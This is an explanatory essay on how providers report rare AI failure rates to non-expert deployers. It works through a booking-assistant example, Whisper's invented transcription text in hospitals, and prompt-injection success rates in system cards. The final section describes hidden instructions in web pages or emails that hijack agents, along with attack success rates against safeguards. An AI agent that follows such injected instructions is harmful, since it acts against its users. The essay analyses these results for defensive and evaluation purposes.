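# Communicating rare AI failure rates to deployers who are not experts

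## What a tail failure rate is and who has to act on it

Many companies that sell AI products pay another organisation for access to a model, add their own instructions and connect it to their own data. The organisation that makes the model available is the *provider*. The business, public body or developer that builds a product or service on it is the *deployer*. A deployer with no staff trained in model evaluation or statistics is a *non-expert deployer*.

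A *tail failure rate* is the rate of a failure so rare that ordinary testing seldom or never shows it, though it will occur at the scale of real use. Deployers have to act on these rates because they choose where to use the model and answer to the customer when it fails. But usually only providers can measure the rates, so deployers depend on what providers disclose and on being able to understand it.

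Suppose a small company runs a booking assistant on a model bought from another company. Customers type what they want, and the assistant checks a calendar and confirms a time. It handles 2,000 conversations a day. Occasionally it confirms an appointment that does not exist, and the customer arrives to find the door locked. Nobody at the company has studied statistics. The owner wants to know how often this will happen and whether to spend money on fixing it.

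### Rates, denominators and exposure

A *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. The *denominator* is what the rate is "per", such as a message, a conversation, an attack attempt, a test scenario or a year. A figure without a denominator is close to useless. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write decision aids for patients, objects to the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify which people or what period. The primer prefers to give the chance as 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes every year.

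A failure rate can change a good deal depending on whether it is measured per request or per conversation. Anthropic (2026), which provides the Claude models, tested its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 on requests that break its rules on elections, such as requests to spread false voting information. The model failed on 0 of 300 individual requests. When a simulated user pressed it over several messages, it failed in about 1% of conversations through the interface that developers use and 2% on Anthropic's own chat site. Both results are correct, but a deployer whose customers hold conversations, and sometimes push, should look at the per-conversation rate.

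*Exposure* is the number of occasions for failure a deployer will have in a given period. For the booking company, it is 60,000 conversations in 30 days, or 730,000 in a year. If p is the failure rate and n is the exposure, the expected number of failures is p × n. At a rate of 1 failure in 10,000 conversations, the company's expected number of failures is 73 a year.

The chance of seeing at least one failure takes one more step. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one failure is

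1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of at least one failure is 18% on a single day and about 99.8% over 30 days (1 − 0.9999^60,000). The company is therefore almost certain to see a failure in any given month, even though the rate looks negligible on the page.

The formula assumes that every conversation carries the same risk and that failures are independent, but real failures often are not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version in which each query has its own probability of triggering the failure, and they find that much of the risk often sits in the few worst queries. If the booking assistant fails on one particular phrase, or a software update breaks the calendar link, the failures will cluster. Clustering does not change the average, so the expected count of 73 still holds, but the 99.8% does not. The company might have several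 months with few or no failures and then many in one afternoon.

### What a clean test rules out

Before launch, the owner tests the assistant on 300 made-up bookings, and all 300 go through. That is a reasonable amount of work for a small firm, but she learns very little from it about the tail failure rate. If the assistant fails on 1 in 10,000 bookings, a run of 300 tests has no failures 97% of the time.

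Providers face the same problem on a larger scale. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in use. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that a newly trained model often has a high rate of undesirable output, which later training and controls make improbable but not impossible. This adds to the problem, because the bad outputs then stop appearing in tests but still reach the public.

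Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. They reminded them of the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the highest rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence, called the *upper bound*, is about 3/n. To derive it, find the event rate p at which n clean results in a row would have a 1-in-20 chance. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

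For the owner's 300 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate could still be anything up to that, and at 1% she would get 20 phantom appointments a day. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, she would need 30,000 tests without a failure, which is fifteen days of her real traffic, with someone checking every booking.

The same calculation applies to the provider's figures. Anthropic tested a model on 300 harmful election requests and found no failures, which leaves an upper bound of 1% of such requests. In the same test, the model refused 0.33% of 300 legitimate requests. That figure is less precise than it looks, because it represents a single refusal and the upper bound is about 1.6%. Turning a rate per harmful request into failures per year requires a *base rate*, meaning how common something is in the material a system will receive, before the system judges it. If one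 conversation in 500 contained a harmful election request, a deployer with 730,000 conversations a year would see 1,460 of them, and the 1% bound would allow up to about 15 failures.

The rule's result is only as reliable as the tests. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are nearer to ten tests than to 300. Invented bookings may also be tidier than the ones customers make, in which case the bound applies only to invented bookings. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, includes a question that AI testers could also use: how thorough were the methods used to detect the failure? An owner who reads the assistant's confirmations but never checks the calendar will record no failures, even if some bookings are wrong.

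A bound can also be valid but too loose to use. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes a drug tested on 6,000 patients for six months each (3,000 patient-years) with no cases of liver failure. The upper bound on the rate of liver failure is 1 per 1,000 patient-years. The rate in people not taking the drug might be 1 per 100,000, so the drug could multiply the risk many times over and the trial results would look the same.

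### Where a deployer would look for the rate

The obvious place to report a tail failure rate is the *model card*, a document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that a card of one or two pages accompany every released model. It would list what the model is and is not for, how its performance varies between groups of people and between conditions, what types of error it makes, and confidence intervals where possible. The developer would also identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm was and how severe, or note that it had considered these questions and could not answer them. The card's intended readers included organisations deciding whether to adopt a model and software developers building products on one.

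That is close to what the booking company needs, but the proposal was developed around more common failures. One of its two worked examples is a program that detects smiles in photographs, whose error rates all fell between 4% and 14%. Any decent test set will show errors that common. The template has no heading for a failure that nobody has seen yet. According to *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for standard evaluation reports, the template also predates general-purpose AI and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they left the question of how different readers interpret and use the information to future work.

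A *system card* is a longer document, published with a model's release, that reports tests of the model and its *safeguards*. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and other controls that a provider or deployer adds around a model. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, uses "system card" in a slightly different, older sense, for a document that explains how a whole AI system, often several models working together, performs a specific task. Meta proposed such cards in 2022 because a card for one model gives an incomplete picture of the system around it. OpenAI told NTIA that a system's effects also depend on use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

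Providers now tend to publish test reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 reports results from pre-release evaluations, including tests of the model's abilities with chemical and biological weapons and in automated AI research. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* notes that the term "system card" is still used loosely, since one organisation may use it for an application and another for a family of models and the decision to release them. NTIA found that the contents of these documents vary so much that readers struggle to compare models, or to tell what a provider does not know from what it has chosen to leave out.

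Neither document covers the booking assistant. The company has added its own instructions and calendar, and the provider has not tested that combination. Any rate the owner finds is a starting point for estimating her product's rate.

### When a rate should change a decision

Suppose she finds a usable figure anyway. It bears on whether to deploy at all, and on which tasks to hand over (answering questions about opening hours, perhaps, but not cancelling paid appointments). It also bears on how much human review and monitoring to pay for and what insurance to buy. For most of this a sound decision is a comparison between two sums of money. One is the expected yearly loss:

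rate × exposure × cost per failure

The other is the price of a safeguard. If the safeguard prevents more expected loss than it costs, buy it.

Say a phantom appointment costs the company $60 in refunds and staff time. At 1 in 10,000 the expected loss is 73 × $60, or $4,380 a year. A small program that compares each confirmation with the calendar costs $1,500 a year and catches four failures in five. It prevents about $3,500 of loss, so it is worth having. The alternative is to pay someone to read every conversation. At one minute each and $20 an hour that costs about $243,000, and if the reader also catches four in five it is absurd at this rate. At other rates it isn't:

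| True failure rate | Chance that 300 tests all pass | Failures a year | Expected yearly loss | Calendar check pays? | Reading everything pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 7,300 | $438,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 730 | $43,800 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 73 | $4,380 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 7 | $438 | No | No |

The owner needs to know only whether the failure rate is above or below each of two break-even points. Considered separately, reading everything is worthwhile if the rate is above roughly 1 in 144, and the calendar check is worthwhile if it is above roughly 1 in 23,000. Her 300 clean tests give an upper bound of 1 in 100, which is above both points, so she can't yet rule out either check. About 430 clean tests would be enough to justify not reading everything. To justify skipping the calendar check, she would need about 70,000, so she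 has to rely on somebody else's evidence for that.

The rule has limits, the most serious being that when one failure can end the business, the chance that it happens even once matters more than the average loss. A failure that costs $4.38 million and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year has the same expected loss as the 73 phantom appointments, $4,380. A company with $300,000 in the bank can absorb the appointments but not the $4.38 million loss. Insuring against that loss for $6,000 a year is sensible, even though it loses money on average.

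The rule is also hard to apply when nobody knows what a failure costs. If the assistant shows one customer another's details, the company might only have to apologize or it might face a lawsuit, and a more precise failure rate won't help the owner predict which. Sometimes she can instead calculate what it costs to prevent each failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the calendar check prevents about 58 failures a year for $1,500, or about $26 each, so she only has to judge whether a failure costs more than $26. That is easy for a missed appointment. A privacy breach is likely to cost more, but she has to guess how much more to decide whether a more expensive safeguard is worth it. Part of the cost may also fall on the customer at the locked door, and the calculation includes that part only if the company chooses to count it.

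### Understanding, felt risk and action

Providers may publish a failure rate with different goals. In the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), Noel Brewer of the University of North Carolina distinguishes sharing information, changing beliefs and changing behaviour. He criticises sharing information for its own sake, giving the example of the drug package insert, which is printed in tiny type on paper folded half a dozen times. He counts both knowing a fact and feeling at risk as beliefs.

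Understanding a probability needs to be separated from how likely the event feels and what readers do about it, because these can differ. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a paper on osteoporosis, reports that patients often perceive their fracture risk as low or intermediate when their calculated risk is 20% or more. Reviews of the evidence on health numbers separate these outcomes for the same reason. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, covers whether readers can identify, recall, compare and calculate with a probability. *Part 2* covers how likely the event feels and what readers then intend or do.

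For the booking company, understanding means that the owner can convert "1 in 10,000" into 73 failures a year. Felt risk is whether 73 seems like a lot to her, and action is whether she buys the calendar check. She might do the sum correctly but feel no concern, skip the check, and lose the $2,000 a year it would have saved her on balance. She might instead be so alarmed that she hires people to read every conversation, which would cost far more, so more alarm is not always better. Brewer advises trying to change behaviour when one course is right for nearly everyone, as when the FDA tells people not to eat recalled eggs, and trying to change beliefs when the right course depends on the person. Deployers differ in exposure and in what a failure costs them, so a single instruction will rarely suit them all.

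Action is also the hardest of these to measure. In the same guide, Julie Downs of Carnegie Mellon University warns that stated intentions predict behaviour poorly, especially when they are abstract. A plan to give blood at 3:15 today in one's own building predicts a donation better than a general intention to help others. An owner's statement to a researcher that she would "monitor the system more closely" is therefore weak evidence that she will pay for more monitoring.

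## Whisper in hospitals: a warning without a rate

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns recorded speech into text, for anyone to download and build on. OpenAI published a model card with it, following the template of Mitchell and colleagues, and advised against using the model where errors have serious consequences. Two years later, clinicians in 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool to write up their consultations. The card gave no failure rate, and the rates outsiders have since reported range from about 1% of transcripts to nearly all of them.

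### The wording of the warning

In its *Model Card* for Whisper, OpenAI recommends against using the model "in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", because there "flaws in accuracy can lead to pronounced flaws in outcomes". The card doesn't mention medicine. The warning is one sentence in the third paragraph under "Evaluated Use", between cautions about recording people without their consent and using the model to classify them. Earlier in the card, OpenAI describes Whisper as "potentially quite useful" to developers and urges them to test it in their own setting before deploying it.

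Under a different heading, "Performance and Limitations", OpenAI warned of the failure that later caused the trouble. Transcripts may include text that nobody spoke, which engineers call hallucination. OpenAI guessed that this happens because the model predicts likely next words while it transcribes the audio. It didn't connect this failure to the advice against high-risk use. Both passages still appear, word for word, in the card for a later version, *Whisper large-v3-turbo*.

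Others softened the advice when they repeated it. Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large*, an entry in its cloud catalogue, recommends using the model "with caution in high-risk domains", and IT Brew attributed the same phrase to OpenAI. A hospital that uses the tool with caution can feel that it has complied. According to *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, OpenAI told Fox that its policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper on its own servers, whereas the card for the downloadable model only recommends against them.

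The company Nabla trained its own version of Whisper to transcribe and summarise medical consultations. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, according to the Associated Press report *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits.

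### How often Whisper invented text

The best measurement comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). Schellmann is an author of both this study and the Associated Press story, so the two are not independent. The researchers used nearly 40 hours of recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 roughly sentence-long segments, averaging 10 seconds, and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

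Checking some 26,000 transcripts by hand would have taken a long time, so the researchers compared two Whisper runs on the same audio. Invented text tended to change between runs, while the transcription of real speech stayed much the same. They picked out and read the segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than a human transcript. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added instructions for dipping sticks in egg wash.

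The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained it, or 1.2%, which is the source of the paper's "roughly 1%". The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

The researchers classed 38% of the 312 as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, while 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% imitated an authority, such as by thanking viewers or giving a web address. A clinic would worry most about the made-up details, which appeared in about 1 transcript in 650.

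Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the others. Recordings of speakers with aphasia were also 41% non-speech, compared with 15% for the others, and the researchers suspect that Whisper fills pauses with words. But pauses can't fully explain the invented text, because segments containing it averaged 29% non-speech, only slightly more than the 26% in the rest.

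In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers reran the 187 segments and found invented text in only 12. Those segments had failed in 312 of 374 runs that spring, so luck doesn't explain the drop. OpenAI had fixed most of the known cases, but the new overall rate remained uncertain. A fresh random sample of 250 segments contained one new invention, which is compatible with a rate as high as 1.9%.

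### Why 1%, 8 in 10 and 40% can all be right

Other people found much higher rates. A University of Michigan researcher told Burke and Schellmann that he had found invented text in eight of every ten public-meeting transcripts he inspected, before he tried to improve the model. A developer reported invented text in nearly every one of 26,000 transcripts. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of 301,317 clips with no speech in them.

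| Source | Denominator | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | A 10-second segment of an interview | About 1% |
| Michigan researcher, in Burke and Schellmann | The transcript of a public meeting | 8 in 10 |
| Barański and colleagues | A clip containing no speech | 40.3% |

A meeting contains many segments, and an invention in any one of them makes the transcript faulty. If 1% of segments contained an invention, the transcript of a meeting only 27 minutes long would have an 80% chance of containing at least one. So the Michigan figure could come from a model no worse than the one Koenecke and colleagues tested.

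The 40.3% measures how often Whisper produces words when the correct transcript is blank. The trivial phrases "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of that output. To apply the 40.3% to a consultation, a deployer would need to know how much of it passes without speech, such as while the doctor examines the patient or types. Barański and colleagues also took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. They detected invented text in 0.3% of the results with one second of added sound, 11.9% with 10 seconds, and 44.5% with 30 seconds.

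For a 20-minute consultation, the conversion runs as follows. Twenty minutes is 1,200 seconds, or 120 segments of 10 seconds. At 1% per segment, the formula for at least one failure gives

1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70%

A consultation would contain 1.2 inventions on average. If 13% of inventions concern names, relationships or health, about 14% of consultations would contain at least one of these. A clinic manager who reads "1%" would probably make a different decision about the same software than one who reads "70%".

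The 70% figure assumes that segments are independent and equally risky, but invented text probably clusters around long pauses and in particular patients' speech. If invented passages came in groups of four, only about a quarter of consultations would contain any. Koenecke and colleagues also fed Whisper one sentence at a time, though it can process 30 seconds of audio at once. If the risk were 1% per 30-second stretch, the 70% would fall to 33%. These estimates are all for unmodified Whisper in spring 2023, not the version Nabla had trained.

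### Nabla's reply

Nabla (2024) responded two days after the Associated Press story. It said Whisper's limitations were why it had spent three years and $5 million on its own model, using 7,000 hours of hand-annotated medical recordings. A second stage turns the transcript into a draft note for the patient's record, splits the note into single facts, and uses a language model to look for proof of each one in the transcript and the patient's details. Only facts with definitive proof count as valid. Professional medical scribes evaluate each new version of the system, and the product reminds clinicians to review and edit every note while the visit is fresh.

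Nabla also tracks those edits and collects comments, which it described as "a precise measure of real-world performance". It had processed 9 million consultations in two years and heard from nearly 10,000 physicians. Nabla said the physicians sometimes reported transcription errors, but that hallucination had "never been reported as a significant issue".

Nabla's tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", the company's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, told the Associated Press. The company added that clinicians could store a recording if their employer allowed it and the patient consented, but that keeping every recording would cause more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Privacy is a respectable reason, since these are conversations about people's health, but erasing the audio weakens the other safeguards. The second stage checks the note against the transcript,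 so if Whisper has invented an allergy, the transcript will support it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". That is slightly too strong, because the clinician was in the room and will remember some of what the patient said, though without a recording that memory is the main check left.

Counts of edits and complaints include only the errors that somebody notices. Nabla's *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation* describes the number of edits as "an excellent passive indicator of quality", but that number falls both when notes improve and when clinicians stop reading them closely. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of such tools, warns that a fluent note may discourage the scrutiny it needs. Some errors are hard for even a careful reader to spot. *Transcription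 Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of "upper right canine" becoming "upper left canine".

Surveying users can produce very different results from waiting for complaints. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial of a similar note-taking tool, in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations. Because this is a share of staff rather than notes, and comes from a different trial, it can't be used as Nabla's rate. Still, it suggests that a lack of spontaneous reports is weak evidence that hallucinations are rare.

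Nabla then tested its own model more directly. In *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Raison and Humeau ran the 187 segments from the Koenecke study through it, and reviewers found no invented text in three passes. This is good evidence that Nabla had fixed those particular failures, but poor evidence about the overall rate, because Whisper had failed on these segments and another model may fail on different ones. Koenecke and colleagues had already found no comparable inventions when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. Even if the 187 had been a random sample, the upper bound on the rate would be 1.6%, above Whisper's 1.4% on the full set.

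Nabla's other figures don't show how often its tool invents text. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a bulletin for health organisations, quotes a marketing claim of "95% note accuracy", which could mean that 95% of notes are correct or that each note is 95% correct. Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* compares models by their error rates on words and medical terms. Koenecke and colleagues caution that word error rates can hide invented text, since a misheard word and a made-up one count the same.

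Reviewers could have obtained a usable figure from the stored recordings. If they had compared 300 typical recordings with their transcripts and found nothing invented, they could have put an upper bound of 1% on the share of consultations with invented text. That would still allow up to 70,000 affected transcripts over 7 million visits, but a hospital could have planned around it.

### What a deployer could have used

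OpenAI may not have had a rate for medical consultations in 2022, and nobody could expect it to test every use. But it could have described the conditions that trigger the failure and published a rate for a few of them, with the denominator. A developer who knew that Whisper tends to invent sentences during silence could have removed the silence before transcription. Barański and colleagues tried this on speech padded with other sounds, using a program that cuts out everything except voices. The share of transcripts with detected inventions fell from about 21% to 0.2%. A deployer could also have kept each recording until the clinician had approved the note.

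The card's advice to test in one's own setting was sound but too general, because the failure rate depends heavily on the recordings. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, searched 8,000 clips from each of seven collections for long repetitions and for words transcribed where a voice detector detected no speech. He found such failures in 54.7% of clips from a collection of noisy YouTube audio, 2.9% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones and 0.01% of clips of carefully read speech. A developer who tested a few hundred clips of carefully read speech would probably see no failures.

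We can't tell from this case whether a rate would have kept Whisper out of hospitals. Companies that read the model card and chose a different model don't appear in news stories, so nobody knows how many the warning deterred. Nabla went ahead, but it says Whisper's known limitations shaped what it built. It was also an expert deployer that could train its own model. Staff at the clinics that bought the finished tool may never have seen the card. A rate might even have reassured them if it had been the 1% per segment figure.

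### Whisper in 2025 and 2026

Newer versions of Whisper still produce text when no one is speaking. Zolkepli got words from large-v3 on 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 97% of 600 music clips. When he counted any output, even a lone full stop, both figures rose to 100%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports text on 76% of clips from UrbanSound8K, a collection of street sounds, with Whisper's standard silence filter on. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports 95% for the same model and collection. A deployer comparing published rates could easily conclude that one product is better than another when only the test methods differ.

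Some fixes also lose real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala altered the model's internal signals when silence seemed likely, which cut the invention rate from 76% to under 3%. But the altered model discarded 1.4% to 2.9% of real speech clips, while the original discarded almost none. Zolkepli tested a version that a Malaysian developer had trained to output no text when nobody is speaking. It produced words on 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. However, it recovered only 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. A clinic choosing by the invention rate alone would pick the model that leaves out more of what the patient said. Zolkepli also notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models, doesn't offer Whisper's silence settings, so a deployer who switches to it can lose that safeguard.

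OpenAI now has other transcription models, and *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) explains how to switch. Developers still download Whisper large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month, by Zolkepli's count. OpenAI did report that a model dated December 2025 produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence. This is a ratio, so the newer model's failure rate depends on how often Whisper v2 failed. If Whisper v2 produced 500 hallucinations in 1,000 clips, the newer model produced about 50, and if Whisper v2 produced 10, the newer model produced about one.

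## Prompt injection rates in system cards

OpenAI's card for Whisper gave deployers a warning but no rate. Providers published dozens of rates for prompt injection in 2026, and a deployer has to work out which applies. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) reads, such as a web page or an email. If the attack succeeds, the model follows the instruction as if the user had given it.

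Press accounts of these rates differed widely. In spring 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser "31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged". After Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 5, in July, The Decoder published an article headlined *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Both accounts draw on the same kind of test, with ten attacks on each of 129 web environments.

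### The tables for Claude Opus 5

In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests in three settings: browsing the web, writing code, and operating a computer through its screen. Each test has multiple scenarios, and the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts at each one. For each test, Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

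| Setting | Tries per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

The coding and computer-use tests used safeguards called "probes", which check incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test used "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which adds a second filter that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take.

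The card also includes results from an external benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. It contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

### What moves the number

Coding looks much safer than browsing by the share of attempts that succeeded (0.56% against 3.70%), but much worse by the share of scenarios that attackers broke at least once (a third against 9%). Much of this reversal comes from the number of attempts allowed. The coding attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, while the browser attacker had ten.

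Which model looks safer can depend on whether a system card reports attack success by attempt or by scenario. With probes on, attackers succeeded in 0.09% of coding attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, half the rate for Opus 5, but they broke five scenarios with Sonnet and four with Opus. For Claude Mythos 5, turning the probes on lowered the success rate per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of broken scenarios from eight to eleven. Some of this is noise because so few attacks succeeded, but a deployer who saw only one of the two measures would not know that they disagree.

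It is hard to guess from the success rate of a single attempt how quickly the risk grows with more attempts. The Decoder reported Gray Swan results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had carried the same independent 4.7% risk, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time.

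The relevant number of attempts depends on the attacker a deployer expects. An attacker who hides one instruction on a public web page gets about one try at each agent that reads it, so the single-attempt rate applies. One who targets a particular company may keep trying until something works. Anthropic considers its tests generous to the attacker, since outsiders don't usually know how a product is set up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is a fair point about attacks on a single company, but it is less reassuring about the web page because, as Anthropic also notes, one planted instruction can compromise every agent that reads it.

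Testing with a fixed list of known attacks usually gives a lower success rate than testing with an attacker who learns from failure. Anthropic cautions that a model can resist established attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Its external benchmark is a fixed list, though a hard one, because the testers kept attacks that had worked across several models. For coding, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks during testing. But Shade had refined its attacks on earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5, so the 0.56% rate may be lower than an attacker could achieve after practising on Opus 5 itself.

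Settings that sound harmless can also change the attack rate. Anthropic tested most models with and without "thinking", an option that has the model write out its reasoning before it acts. For Opus 4.8, thinking raised the attack rate in the browser test from 17.8% to 31.5% and lowered it in the coding test from 17.44% to 7.03%. The 31.5% reported in the press was the higher of the two browser results.

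### Safeguards and the bare API

The largest gap in the tables is between the rates with and without safeguards, and which rate applies depends on how a deployer gets the model. Auto mode comes with Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Cowork and the Chrome extension. A company that builds its own product usually connects through the API, the interface that lets one program call another. VentureBeat warned buyers that the model comes without those safeguards on the API, and advised them to get written confirmation of which rate would apply to their integration. For a browsing agent that uses the API without added safeguards, the starting point is 3.70%, because the zero rate was measured with safeguards on.

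Customers who use Cowork without auto mode fit neither column. Anthropic says Cowork always runs with at least the probes, which it left out of the first column to show how the model behaves by itself. These customers' rate is therefore somewhere between 0% and 3.70%, but the card doesn't give it.

The choice of model also depends on whether safeguards are in place. Without them, the browser attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded against any of the three. Someone building on the API therefore has a strong reason to prefer Sonnet 5 for browsing, at least for this hazard, but someone buying the finished product has almost no reason to.

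An attack success rate reported "with safeguards" is too vague unless the provider says which safeguards were used. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards lowered the rate by only 0.4 percentage points, so a deployer told only that safeguards were on could wrongly assume a large reduction.

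### What zero in 129 rules out

None of the 129 scenarios broke within ten attempts. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the share that would break is 3/129, or about 2.3%, so it could still be as high as one in 43 scenarios of this kind.

This bound is based on scenarios rather than attempts because ten attacks on one web page, like ten rewordings of one question, are closer to one test than to ten. The attackers made ten attempts at each scenario, 1,290 in all. Counting every attempt would give a bound of 3/1,290, or 0.23%, which is ten times lower.

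The column without safeguards shows how closely related the attempts are. About 48 attempts succeeded there, all of them in 11 scenarios. Within those scenarios more than four attempts in ten worked, and in the other 118 none did. That pattern corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between attempts on the same scenario. To find how many independent trials a clustered set is worth, statisticians divide the total by

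1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation. Here that is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, so 1,290 attempts are worth about 280 independent ones. The bound on the rate per attempt comes to about 1.1%. This assumes that attempts cluster as much with auto mode on as with it off, which nobody can check when there are no successes to look at. The bound on scenarios stays at 2.3% however many times the attackers repeat themselves. To bring it down tenfold, Anthropic would need about 1,300 scenarios.

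A single successful attack on Opus 5 with auto mode would have changed the evidence little, but its headline result would no longer have been zero. Opus 4.8 with auto mode failed once in the 1,290 attempts, which Anthropic reports as 0.08% of attempts and 1 of 129 scenarios. The upper bound on the share of scenarios broken is about 3.6% when one of 129 is broken and 2.3% when none is. These figures are not enough to tell whether Opus 5 with auto mode is safer than Opus 4.8 with auto mode.

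These results cover only scenarios like the ones tested. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger said he had an attack that beat auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict the browser result, since it concerns a different product and an attack that wasn't in the test, but it shows that a rate of zero in one setting gives little assurance about another. In September, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI was discussing tests of the model's alignment, but the caution would apply equally to prompt injection results.

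### Clustered failures

The coding table shows what clustering does to an average. If all attempts on Opus 5 had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of breaking a given scenario in 200 tries would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200 ≈ 67%

and about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have broken. In fact 13 did. The attackers had about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, and those 45 fell in a third of the scenarios, where the success rate averaged 1.7%. In the other 27 scenarios the attackers made 5,400 attempts and got nowhere.

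The computer-use test is more extreme. Its attack success rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts amounts to 15 successes, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 7.5% of the time in that scenario.

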